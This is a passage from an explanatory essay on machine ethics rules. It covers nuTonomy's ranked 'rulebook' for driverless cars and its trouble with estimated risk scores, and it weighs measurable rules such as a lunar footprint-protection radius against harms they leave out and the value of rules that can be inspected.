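Driverless cars have many more rules to reconcile. In 2019 Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, published a format for this called a rulebook. Each rule scores every possible drive by how badly it breaks the rule, and the designers rank the rules by priority. If the ranking is complete, the car compares two drives on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

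Suppose avoiding collisions ranks above staying out of closed lanes, which ranks above saving time. If a truck stops suddenly and an empty closed lane is the only way to avoid hitting it, the car may enter the lane. If the car is only stuck in traffic, neither waiting nor entering the lane would cause a collision, so the car stays out however long the delay. The ranking creates a precise exception that an absolute ban on closed lanes lacks.

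Designers can leave two rules unranked relative to each other, in which case the rulebook may not determine which of two drives is better. Censi and colleagues worked out which later changes preserve the priorities already set. For example, a company can add a comfort rule at the bottom of the ranking without weakening the safety rules.

Strict ranking has a weakness when the scores are estimates. If the car predicts a collision risk of 0.0011 in its own lane and 0.0010 in the closed one, it enters the closed lane to satisfy the first rule and never applies the second. Designers can treat such small differences as ties, but they then have to choose a threshold. A rulebook would not have kept Waymo's cars out of the construction zones in spring 2026 if the cars had overestimated the other hazards on the freeway.

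### What the numbers leave out

Every rule in these examples depends on a distance, a speed, a temperature or a predicted accident. One can object that such rules cover only the part of ethics that we know how to measure. The 75-metre circle keeps a rover off Neil Armstrong's footprints but would allow a company to put up a billboard 76 metres from the lander. The consequence engine does not score whether the person wants to be stopped, or whether a shouted warning would be more respectful than a collision. It also rates an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. Dennis and colleagues expect this to be too simple for robots in the home, where a duty to report a problem can conflict with a person's privacy.

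Measurable rules may also draw attention away from what they don't cover. California and New Mexico have listed 106 objects at the Apollo 11 site as historic, but according to National Geographic, the listings cover neither the ground nor the footprints. An inventory can list objects, but a footprint is part of the ground, which no state may claim. A rover that avoided all 106 objects could still destroy the footprints, which most people would want to save.

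Some harms are better dealt with before anyone writes a rule for the robot. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places, recommends that developers look for "ethical hazards" early and remove them from the design. These hazards include monitoring that turns into surveillance of workers and bias hidden in training data.

The usual reply is that an explicit rule can be inspected and disputed. Anyone who reads the scores of 4 and 10 can work out that three collisions outweigh a fall, and argue that they should not. A neural network trained on human judgements might make the same trade-off without anyone noticing. For similar reasons, the white paper recommends that engineers be able to find out why a system made a decision, and that an analysable governor check any component they can't analyse. COSPAR's limit for water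 activity, for example, is a published number, so biologists know which experiments could prove it wrong.

This is a good argument for writing rules down, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. People can read a rule to see what it contains, but somebody still has to notice what is missing, and the capture-the-flag study by Siu and colleagues showed that people find that hard too. Outsiders can also dispute only the rules they are allowed to see. Waymo's priorities for closed lanes are unpublished, so the road workers in those lanes can't examine them.
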